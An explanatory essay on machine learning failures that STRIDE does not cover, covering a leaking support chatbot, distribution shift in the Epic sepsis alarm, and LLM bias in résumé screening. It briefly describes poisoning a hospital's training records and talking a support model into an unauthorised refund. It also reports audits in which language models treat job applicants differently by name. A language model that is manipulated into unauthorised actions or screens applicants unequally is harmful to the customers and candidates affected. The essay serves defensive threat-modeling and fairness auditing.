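# Machine learning failures that STRIDE's six threat categories do not cover

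## What STRIDE asks, and when a failure falls outside it

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of security threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote it at Microsoft in 1999, and software teams still use it to work out how a system's security could fail, preferably before building the system.

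STRIDE is harder to apply to machine learning systems. Their behaviour comes more from data than from rules a programmer wrote, and some of the harm they do involves no adversary, meaning a person or group trying to make the system serve an end its owner does not want. A model can rank job applicants differently by group, or recommend a software package that does not exist, even when everyone involved behaves properly. A harmful outcome that no adversary caused is an unintentional failure. STRIDE covers many unintentional failures, so a failure does not fall outside it just because no adversary caused it.

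### Threat modeling and its four questions

Threat modeling means studying a design before or during building to find what could go wrong with its security and what to do about it. Much current practice follows four questions that Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modeling at Microsoft, settled on between 2006 and 2014. Shostack (2024) explains their wording in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*. The first is "What are we working on?", which a team often answers with a whiteboard sketch that it later turns into a proper diagram. An earlier version said "you" instead of "we", which sounded like a consultant's inspection. The second is "What can go wrong?" The third, "What are we going to do about it?", avoids the word "fix" because a team may also redesign a feature, accept a risk or pass it to someone else. The fourth, "Did we do a good job?", began as a check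 that the team had a diagram and had found some threats. It later also covered whether anyone fixed them and whether the team would do threat modeling again.

STRIDE is one aid for answering the second question, "What can go wrong?", but it covers only some of the possible answers. Shostack chose that wording partly so that teams wouldn't argue about what counts as a threat, and he points out that people can ask all four questions about crossing a busy street. "The sales forecast could be wrong" is therefore a valid answer that belongs in the team's discussion, even though no STRIDE category would have led them to it.

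### The 1999 memo and its six categories

The memo behind the checklist appeared on April 1, 1999 in Interface, an internal Microsoft journal, and did not become public for more than a decade. According to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, the memo was new because it gave engineers a structured way to look for threats themselves, while other papers of the time passed on experts' conclusions.

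*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), written for teams building Windows, Office and Exchange, begins by defining three terms. A threat is "any potential occurrence, malicious or otherwise" that can have an undesirable effect on system resources, such as files or data travelling over a network. A vulnerability is a characteristic of the system that makes the threat possible, such as a missing access check. An attack is what a malicious intruder does to exploit a vulnerability, and it is the only one of the three that requires malice.

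Threats in each category violate a security property, a condition the system is supposed to keep. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues in Microsoft's developer magazine, pairs each category with the property it violates, using "authentication" for what the table below calls authenticity. The examples come from that article, the memo, and a chart that Shostack used to teach Microsoft's product teams.

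| Threat | Property it violates | What the property requires | Ordinary software example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | The system has established who its users are | A web page imitates the logon screen and collects passwords |
| Tampering | Integrity | Only the right people change data, and only in the right ways | Someone alters a program file on disk |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Nobody can do something and later deny it | A salesperson overwrites old figures and denies it |
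| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Data reaches only the people meant to have it | Someone publishes a list of customers on a web site |
| Denial of service | Availability | The system is ready when needed and performs acceptably | Someone fills a database until it stops taking requests |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | The system explicitly allows or denies each user access | A user with a limited account becomes an administrator |

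### Applying the categories to a diagram

Teams apply STRIDE to each part of a system separately. They first draw a data flow diagram, with circles for processes, pairs of parallel lines for data stores, rectangles for outside parties who deal with the system and arrows for the data moving between them. A dotted line marks a trust boundary, where data or control passes between parties with different rights. In the method that Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, calls "STRIDE per element", the type of element determines which threats teams check for. They check data flows and data stores for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, outside parties for spoofing and repudiation, and processes for all six threats.

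Hernan and colleagues use the example of an invented company, Fabrikam, whose salespeople send accounting files to a central server that computes weekly sales reports. The data collection part of the diagram has five elements: the salesperson, the flow of files, the process that collects and analyzes them, the flow into the database, and the database. These lead to 2 + 3 + 6 + 3 + 3 = 17 questions, some of which are easy to answer. A competitor could read or change the files as they cross the internet. An attacker could make the server unreachable on the last day of a quarter, when it would do the most harm. One salesperson could claim credit for another's sales. An impostor posing as the collection process could gather everything the sales force submits.

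Other answers take judgement. Hernan and colleagues would put most of their effort into the flow that crosses the internet, but they would still look at the flow into the database. A strict theorist would skip that flow because it lies wholly inside the trust boundary, but the diagram might be wrong about where the database sits. Hernan and colleagues also advise readers not to fuss over labels. If someone deletes a salesperson's machine from the list of approved systems, the salesperson can no longer register sales. That could count as denial of service, but they classify it as tampering.

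They also concede that the exercise cannot prove a system secure. Parts that resist spoofing individually may not resist it when combined, and joining two systems often breaks an assumption that one of them relied on. A limit that matters more for machine learning is that none of the 17 questions is about whether the sales figures are correct. Their security requirements include that the server perform its calculations at least weekly, but not that the calculations be correct.

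### Threats without malice

Kohnfelder and Garg apply "malicious or otherwise" in their examples, several of which need no intruder. Under tampering, they list data corruption from faulty code, including division by zero. Under repudiation, they include a user who deletes sensitive files "inadvertently or maliciously" on a system that keeps no record of it. They count a misconfigured process that uses all the processor's time as denial of service. Their examples of information disclosure include a file system that reuses storage blocks without first clearing the previous owner's data.

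The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes an equally broad view of threats in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*. The guide sorts threat sources into four types: adversarial (hostile attacks), accidental (human errors), structural (failures of equipment or software) and environmental (disasters or breakdowns beyond the organization's control). Only the first type involves an adversary. In NIST's example, a server might go offline because of a denial-of-service attack, a malicious administrator, an administrative mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. Availability is lost in all five cases, though nobody intends harm in the last three.

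Shirey (2007) likewise writes in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, a reference for people who write internet standards, that a threat "may be intentional or not". Accidental threats include human error, equipment malfunction and natural disaster. But Shirey also notes a narrower usage, in which "threat" means only a hostile party with the ability and the intent to attack.

Many later descriptions of STRIDE use that narrower sense. Microsoft's documentation for its Threat Modeling Tool describes tampering as the "malicious modification of data" and suggests that engineers ask how an attacker could change the authentication data. Jawad, Jaskolka and colleagues (2025), in *STRIDESEA*, call the six categories the attacker-centric view of a system and the six properties the defender-centric view. Microsoft's wording varies, though. In its *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*,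 information disclosure is "Leaking sensitive data to unauthorized parties", which describes an effect without specifying its cause.

Security engineers have good reason to consider attackers. A flaw with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in ordinary use may not be worth fixing, but Hernan and colleagues point out that an attacker can create the exact conditions that trigger it. NIST accordingly has organizations estimate likelihood from intent, capability and choice of target for adversaries, and from historical evidence and data for everything else. An adversary therefore changes how often a failure will happen and what will stop it, but has much less effect on which property the failure breaks.

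### Two questions for sorting failures

It helps to consider the cause and the result separately, by asking whether an actor did something it was not authorized to do and whether one of the six properties was violated. Neither answer depends on intent. The actor also need not be a person. Shirey counts automated processes among the entities that can threaten a system, so the unauthorized actor can be an agent, meaning a model that takes actions through tools over many steps.

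| Unauthorized act? | Property violated? | Example | STRIDE category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A thief logs in with a stolen password and copies customer records | Spoofing, then information disclosure |
| No | Yes | A support model shows one customer's order to another who asked about her own | Information disclosure |
| Yes | No | An administrator browses untrusted web sites in breach of procedure, and nothing comes of it | None |
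| No | No | A sales forecast is badly wrong although every login and file was in order | None |

People usually apply STRIDE to deliberate attacks such as theft, but an honest mistake can fall into the same category as an attack. A clerk who accidentally deletes a file he had no permission to touch has acted without authorization and damaged integrity.

Suppose a shop puts a language model on its help page and gives it permission to read the whole order table. A customer logs in and asks when her parcel will arrive, and the model replies with a stranger's name, address and order. She was entitled to log in and ask, and she tried no trick. Nobody attacked anything, yet she received data she had no right to see. This fits exactly the definition of unauthorized disclosure in Shirey's *Threat Consequences* (2000), a "circumstance or event" through which an entity gains access to data it has no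 authorization for. Receiving the data does not count as an unauthorized act by the customer, because the first question is about what an actor did, and she only asked about her parcel.

Kohnfelder and Garg's examples of information disclosure include a similar flaw, in which a server fetches data with its own broad rights instead of those of the client making the request, so the client can get anything the server can. The same fix applies here, which is to have the model look up orders only with the rights of the logged-in customer. This works whether the customer triggers the leak by accident or on purpose, as others may do once they hear about it.

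A team will probably find this leak in advance if it takes the checklist to cover any way an order could be shown to the wrong person. If it looks instead for ways an attacker could read the order records, it may well miss the leak, because there is no attacker.

The administrator in the third row comes from the end of the 1999 memo, where Kohnfelder and Garg discuss problems "beyond the basic threats". They call this privilege misuse and observe that the administrator usually means no harm. If the misuse has no further consequences, no data has leaked or changed, the system is running, and its access rules have worked as configured. The administrator broke a procedure, and Kohnfelder and Garg mostly recommend better policy, with some help from software. A customer who gets the shop's support model to write his school essay, against the terms of use, is in much the same position. If he had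 talked the model into issuing a refund that only staff may issue, authorization would have failed, which is elevation of privilege.

The Fabrikam example can also illustrate the last row. Hernan and colleagues ask in passing whether its database might hold sales predictions. Suppose it does, and a model produces them from five years of past sales. Then the company opens in a new country where people buy differently. Every salesperson logs in properly, the files arrive unaltered, the server runs on time, and the report goes only to the managers who should have it. But the forecast is off by half, and Fabrikam hires far too many people. The company loses money on the extra staff even though all 17 questions could have reassuring answers.

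Even this failure can be made to fit a STRIDE category with some stretching. Hernan and colleagues define availability to include systems that "perform acceptably", and a forecast that is out by half hardly does. It could also count as an integrity failure, since the database now holds false figures, and the memo's own example of faulty code corrupting data lends that reading some support. But in the glossary, Shirey rejects a definition of system integrity that includes logical correctness and reliability, because it mixes several concepts, and advises writers to use separate words for those. Under the definition Shirey prefers, a system has integrity when it performs its intended function free from unauthorized manipulation, deliberate or inadvertent, and nobody manipulated the forecast. A team could still reasonably log a model that overwrites good records with bad ones as tampering, but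 the usual defences against tampering, access checks and signatures, would not have improved Fabrikam's forecast.

An unintentional failure is therefore not necessarily outside STRIDE, since an accident can fall in any of the four rows. A failure falls outside the six categories when all six properties held. This matters for the repairs people have proposed, which are ASTRIDE's added category, the separate checklist for language models in Shostack's *PHANTOM-B* (2026), and Microsoft's catalogues, which list attacks and accidents together. The leak to the innocent customer needs none of these repairs, because Kohnfelder and Garg's fourth category, information disclosure, already covers it. The 1999 list has no entry for failures like Fabrikam's forecast.

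## Distribution shift: a hospital alarm for sepsis

Fabrikam's forecast failed because of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it processes in use. Hospitals face the same problem with software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail. The best-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used. Distribution shift explains only part of its poor results.

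### Three ways the data can change

Let x stand for everything the model reads about a patient, such as temperature, pulse and blood counts. Let y be 1 if the patient develops sepsis and 0 if not. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives how often each combination of readings and outcome occurs. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (2025), a study of hospital records, defines a dataset shift as a difference in this joint distribution between training and test data. For a model in use, that means:

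P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

A joint distribution can be factored as P(x) · P(y | x) or P(y) · P(x | y), and the usual names for types of shift depend on which factor changes.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a hospital starts admitting many more patients over 80. A given set of readings still carries the same risk of sepsis, but the model now receives many combinations of readings for which it had few training examples.

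In label shift, also called prevalence shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) stays the same. A hospital might see sepsis in 2% of its patients when the training hospitals saw it in 10%, even though septic patients look the same in both settings.

In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same readings carry a different risk. During Covid-19, fever and fast breathing that would once have suggested bacterial sepsis often came from a virus. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, a guide for smaller companies that build medical AI, gives the example of a new treatment that changes outcome rates. Changing the definition of sepsis also formally changes P(y | x), because the same patient can then get a different y, and this matters for the Epic case.

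Distribution shift can also cause goal misgeneralization, in which a model keeps its skills but applies them to the wrong goal. But a sepsis alarm only produces a score, so its failures are errors in that score.

### The same alarm with 10% and 2% sepsis

Label shift can ruin an alarm without changing how well it detects sepsis. Suppose an alarm has a sensitivity of 0.80, meaning it goes off for 80% of patients with sepsis, and a specificity of 0.90, meaning it stays silent for 90% of the others.

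| Per 1,000 patients | 10% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without sepsis | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| All alarms | 170 | 114 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 47% | 14% |

If p is the share of patients with sepsis, the last row is

sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

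Both hospitals use identical software, but nurses at the first get about one false alarm for each correct one, while nurses at the second get six. The nurses at the second hospital may well start ignoring the alarm.

The right repair also depends on the type of shift. If sepsis has become rarer and septic patients look the same as before, the hospital should lower all of the model's risk estimates. If sepsis has become rarer only because the patients are younger and have healthier readings, the estimates are already lower, and reducing them further would make them too low. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* (2026), a review that covers drift in medical models, cites work by Roschewitz and colleagues in which confusing these two shifts led to worse estimates after the correction.

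### What Michigan found in 2021

Epic Systems sells the electronic record system that many US hospitals use, and in 2018 it added a sepsis prediction model to that system. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (JAMA Internal Medicine, 2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The records covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, during which the model scored each patient every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, or 7%.

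The main measure of accuracy was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

At an alarm threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It still raised alarms for 6,971 hospitalizations, 18% of the total, and only about 12% of those alarms were correct. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

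Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. The company argued that the threshold was too low for ordinary nurses and doctors, that hospitals must tune the model before using it, and that staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. The threshold argument is a fair point about the number of alarms, but it does not explain the AUC, which covers every possible threshold.

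### How much of the gap was shift

The two AUC figures differ by 0.13 to 0.20, and several things changed between the two measurements. Epic developed the model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Michigan tested it on later patients at its own hospital, so the data could have shifted over time and between places. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a later comparison of hospitals, the model did worse at those with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses.

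But Michigan also counted sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong and colleagues used criteria close to those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Medicare, and left out scores recorded after clinicians had intervened. Karandeep Singh, a senior member of the team, said Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed on how to define the onset and timing of sepsis.

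The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by following the doctor. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that another Michigan team tested the model using only data from before patients had tests or treatment, and it did no better than a coin toss. Relying on antibiotic orders is a design flaw that would exist even if the patients had never changed.

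Nobody can divide the gap exactly among its causes from the published figures, but two later studies each held some factors constant. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, scored one model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, and changed only the definition of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 depending on the definition, a range of 0.09, and the number of septic encounters ranged from 2,366 to 5,832.

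Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, did roughly the reverse, applying a single definition at four health systems. The AUC of Epic's original model ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Differences in patients probably explain a large part of that 0.19 gap, though hospitals also differ in when they order the tests that the definition relies on. Dutta and colleagues worked with Epic's newer model, so their 0.09 does not carry over directly to the 2021 result. Still, both causes look large enough to matter.

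### Alarms during Covid-19

The first wave of Covid-19 changed hospital populations within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the Epic model's alarms at four health systems, with a threshold of 6 and at most one alarm per patient per day. They compared the three weeks before each hospital's first Covid-19 case with the three weeks after. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled planned surgery. Daily alarms rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients who set off an alarm rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan had already turned its alarms off in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many.

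Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the rise in alarms does not prove that it broke, and they offer dataset shift only as a possible cause. Many of the extra alarms may have been correct, because the remaining patients were sicker on average. But cancelled surgery cannot account for the whole rise. If the hospitals had lost only patients who never set off alarms, there would have been 953 alarms among 6,634 patients, or 14%, rather than the actual 21%. Even correct alarms could have been of little use, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

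### What Epic changed, and how version 2 performs

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the original formula, a form of logistic regression with fixed weights, with a large set of decision trees that each hospital can train on its own past patients. It also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires both a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it built the first model. Local training is a direct response to distribution shift, while the new definition addresses the dispute over what counts as sepsis.

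The new version is clearly better. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Currey and Tarabichi in which the AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.90 in one hospital's emergency department. In the four-system validation, which covered 227,091 encounters, version 2 had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 and beat version 1 at every site and threshold.

The model still raises many false alarms. When the four health systems set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the alarms were correct. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss many cases that a lower setting would catch. Results were weakest at the two large referral centers, where sepsis was more common and tended to start later in the stay. All four systems had trained the model locally before switching it on, so their results do not show how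 well it works without local training.

These AUC figures may also overstate the model's performance. Epic advises hospitals to discard scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the validation left out patients who became septic in that hour without one. At Michigan they were 30% of all sepsis cases. Sepsis-3 also relies on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics, so a septic patient whom nobody treated counts as not having sepsis, and an alarm may prompt the orders that later make it look correct.

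Dutta and colleagues avoided that last problem by running the model silently, without showing staff the scores. Its AUC held up when they used only scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. The AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. So the new model may still depend on doctors' suspicions, though much less than the old one did. By Epic's count, more than 100 organizations were still using the old model in August 2025.

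### Poisoned records and changed patients

Local training also gives an attacker a new target, because a hospital's own records now shape its model. Suppose two hospitals train version 2 on last year's records, and a few months later both notice that the alarm misses more sepsis than it used to.

At the first hospital, someone used a stolen password to change several thousand outcomes of older patients from "sepsis" to "no sepsis" before training. The model learned that older patients rarely get sepsis. This is data poisoning, which falls under tampering in STRIDE. At the second hospital, nobody altered the records, but the hospital took over a cancer center after the model was trained. Chemotherapy often lowers white blood cell counts, so an infected cancer patient may lack the high count that the model learned to associate with infection.

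| | Poisoned records | Changed patients |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | The alarm misses more sepsis | The alarm misses more sepsis |
| Are the individual records true? | No | Yes |
| Security property violated | Integrity | None |
| STRIDE category | Tampering | None |
| Access controls and integrity checks | Can block or reveal the change | Find nothing wrong |
| Repair | Restore the true records and retrain | Collect records of the new patients and retrain |

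Only the first hospital has a security failure by the test of an unauthorized act and a violated property. Familiar defences apply there. Access controls limit who can edit outcomes, and a digital signature or checksum reveals when a record no longer matches the approved version. These defences are incomplete, since a clerk who is allowed to edit outcomes could enter false ones.

The same defences detect nothing wrong at the second hospital. The nurse who enters a white cell count is allowed to, and the count is accurate. Every record matches its signature, and so does the model file. These controls check one record or one user at a time, so they miss the change in how often certain kinds of patient appear.

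An equipment error falls somewhere between the two. If a new laboratory machine reports in different units, the records are wrong but nobody meant harm. A team using the 1999 memo's broad reading of STRIDE would count this as tampering, and a check that rejects impossible values might catch it.

### Detecting drift

The second hospital has to compare groups of patients, and it can first do so during local validation, before anyone relies on the alarm. For example, Dutta and colleagues trained their model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023, ran it silently from March to August 2024, and compared its scores with what happened to the patients. They found no decline in its weekly accuracy, although five and a half months is a short time in which to expect one.

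After launch, the hospital has to keep checking the alarm, which is called drift monitoring. This is difficult mainly because outcomes arrive late. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 framework for evaluating medical AI, therefore recommends watching the model's inputs and the spread of its risk scores in the meantime, and periodically retesting it on data from new patients. It also recommends checking subgroups separately, since a stable average can hide a decline in one of them. That would matter at the second hospital if only a small share of its patients had cancer.

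Each signal can mislead. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* suggests treating a rise in alarms as a reason to look for shift. But in the worked example, the drop in sepsis from 10% to 2% cut alarms from 170 to 114 per 1,000 patients, which might look like an improvement. The AUC would not have changed, because it does not depend on how common sepsis is. A hospital therefore also needs to track the share of alarms that are correct. According to the pathology review, a large change in inputs can be harmless, so a monitor that only watches inputs will sometimes raise false alarms.

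Monitoring can work without waiting for outcomes, at least in research. The same review describes Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals. The researchers used a method that detected harmful changes without outcome labels. During Covid-19, a model that they updated whenever the method detected drift did better than one they did not update.

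Automatic updating is risky if poisoning caused the decline. Monitoring would probably detect the decline at the first hospital too, since the alarm misses real patients there, but it would not identify the cause. If that hospital assumed its patients had changed and retrained on the altered records, it would build the attacker's changes into the new model. It should check who edited the outcomes, and when, before it retrains.

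## Bias: automated screening of job applicants

Collecting records of new patients could repair the hospital's alarm after its patients changed, but more records don't always help a company whose hiring software turns away too many women. The company's records may be accurate, recent and complete and still lead to that result. Bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats groups of people, judged against a stated baseline. The choice of baseline can decide whether a difference counts as bias.

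### Four ways a screen becomes unequal

Suppose a company trains a model on ten years of applications and uses it to decide which résumés a recruiter will read. Nobody attacks the model, but it could still pass men more often than women for at least four reasons.

The first is the label, the outcome that the model learns to predict. The company wants to predict who will do the job well, but it doesn't know how the people it never hired would have performed, so it uses its managers' past hiring choices instead. If the managers preferred men to equally qualified women, a model gets its best training score by copying that preference. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) gives the example of a hiring tool that Amazon trained on past hiring data from technical jobs dominated by men. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women", and Amazon has since abandoned it.

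Deleting the columns for sex and race does not solve this, because other fields carry much of the same information. Postcodes, clubs and colleges can indicate race. Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday, has a résumé that lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse, an all-male, historically Black college. A model could estimate his race, sex and age from that line alone. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) masks personal details before scoring, which removes the name but not necessarily such clues.

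Unrepresentative data is a different problem. Suppose the company's records include 900 men and 20 women, and managers interviewed 30% of each. The standard error of that 30% is about 1.5 percentage points for the men and 10 for the women. The model therefore learns little about which career histories predict success for women, and its errors could favour or harm them. Adding more records of women would reduce these errors.

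They don't help in the last case, where the data accurately record an unequal world. If fewer women in an industry have had the chance to manage a team, fewer will have the five years of management experience that predicts success in a senior post. The labels are fair, the sample is complete and the prediction may be correct, but the model still passes fewer women.

### The four-fifths rule and a second measure

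Since 1978, US federal agencies have generally treated a pass rate below four-fifths (0.80) of the highest group pass rate as evidence of adverse impact. If 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women pass a screen, the ratio is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70, which is below the threshold. At least 32 women would have to pass for the ratio to reach 0.80.

The rule does not determine whether the employer broke the law, since an employer can defend a screen by showing that it measures something the job requires. The rule also does not account for sample size. With 100 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. With 1,000 in each group and the same selection rates, the ratio would still be 0.70, but chance alone would very rarely produce such a gap.

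A second measure, often called equal opportunity, compares the share of qualified applicants who pass in each group. Suppose 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 35 | 21 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 5 | 7 |
| All who pass | 40 | 28 |
| Share of qualified applicants who pass | 70% | 70% |

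By this measure the same screen is fair, because it passes 70% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified applicants of either sex. If the company met the four-fifths ratio by passing four more qualified women, 25 of the 30 qualified women would pass, or 83%, and a qualified man could complain that his chance was only 70%.

The second verdict depends on the row for qualified applicants, which can't be worked out from pass rates alone. If 50 women were qualified and 23 of them passed, along with 5 unqualified women, 28 women would still pass. But only 46% of qualified women would pass, so the screen would fail both tests. Someone also has to decide who is qualified. If the company bases this on its managers' past judgements, equal opportunity measures the screen against the same preferences that may have biased it.

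### Résumés that differ only in the name

Experiments can test for bias by using two résumés that are identical except for the name, so that any difference in outcome comes from the name. Economists first did this with human employers. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan found that résumés got 50% more callbacks with White-sounding names than with Black-sounding names. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and reported in 2022 that employers contacted applicants with Black-sounding names less often, by 2.1 percentage points.

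Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the 2022 design with 14 language models in place of employers. They invented four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, giving 24,024 pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. The researchers prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. They also compared male and female names in 48,048 pairs, using 13 of the models.

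The table gives the differences for six of the models, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean that White or male names got more interviews, and negative numbers mean that Black or female names did.

| Model (release) | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | −0.61 | −1.85 |
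| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Only the oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names. Seven of the other 13 favoured Black names by a margin that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested, and six showed no reliable gap. Ten of the 12 newer models favoured women over men, and two showed no gap. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training, which adjusts a model's behaviour after it has learned from text, reversed the direction of the bias. They did not test this, and a single 2023 model is weak evidence of how older models behaved in general.

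Most of these gaps are too small to break the four-fifths rule. GPT-3.5-turbo passed 91% of candidates, so its ratio for race is about 0.98. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which passed only 25%. If that is the average of the rates for men and women, it passed about 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of about 0.79. A five- or six-point gap lowers the ratio much more when few candidates pass.

An average gap of zero can also hide differences in individual decisions. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 pairs (7%), although only their names differed. It favored the White name in 871 of these pairs and the Black name in 904, so the differences nearly cancelled out. Some may be noise, since hosted models do not always repeat an answer exactly, but a fair average does not help a candidate rejected in one of those pairs.

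Other experiments differ on which groups the models favor. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reviews several of them, including a 2025 experiment by An and colleagues with more than 360,000 résumés, in which models scored Black men lower and Black women higher. It also cites a 2024 audit by Wilson and Caliskan that compared models' numerical representations of résumés and job descriptions and found that White-associated names were favored in 85% of comparisons. That figure is the share of comparisons that favored one group, so it cannot be compared with a gap of two or three points in interviews.

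The studies probably disagree partly because their tasks differ. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a test by Rozado of 22 models on 70 professions, in which nearly all the models favored women. It also describes a contrary result, and suggests that the framing of the task and gendered wording in job descriptions may change the direction of the bias. An early study by Veldanda and colleagues (2023) found no detectable effect of race or sex. Gao and colleagues object that it used real résumés that differed in skills and schooling, which makes a small effect of the applicant's name hard to isolate.

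Recruiters do not necessarily correct a model's biased advice. *Linguistic Triggers* describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with a simulated model that had racial preferences. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

### Mobley v. Workday

Name-swapping experiments provide little evidence about proxies such as a college or a gap in employment, which are central to the main US lawsuit on automated screening. The plaintiff, Mobley, is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and has been rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

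US law separates intentional discrimination from disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral harms a protected group. A plaintiff claiming disparate impact does not have to prove intent, but must show a significant disparity, name the practice and show that the practice caused the disparity. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (July 2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. She let the disparate impact claims continue.

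Workday argued that a software vendor is not an employer. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and Lin held that Workday could be an agent if its customers had delegated the rejection of applicants to it, whether software or a person did the rejecting. She declined to treat it as an employment agency because Mobley had not claimed that it finds workers for companies. A judge takes the plaintiff's account as true at that stage, so Lin decided only that the claims could proceed.

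In May 2025 Lin let the case proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 or over. She found that Mobley had met what Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls a "low bar". In March 2026 she ruled that federal age law lets job applicants, not only employees, claim disparate impact (HR Dive, 2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal that point before the case ends (Morse, *Workday Can't Get Quick Appeal In AI Bias Suit*, 2026).

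Three more plaintiffs have joined, claiming sex discrimination and violations of California law. In June 2026 Lin allowed the California claims because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its headquarters there. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she also allowed a claim that the tools screen out ill people based on signs of illness such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

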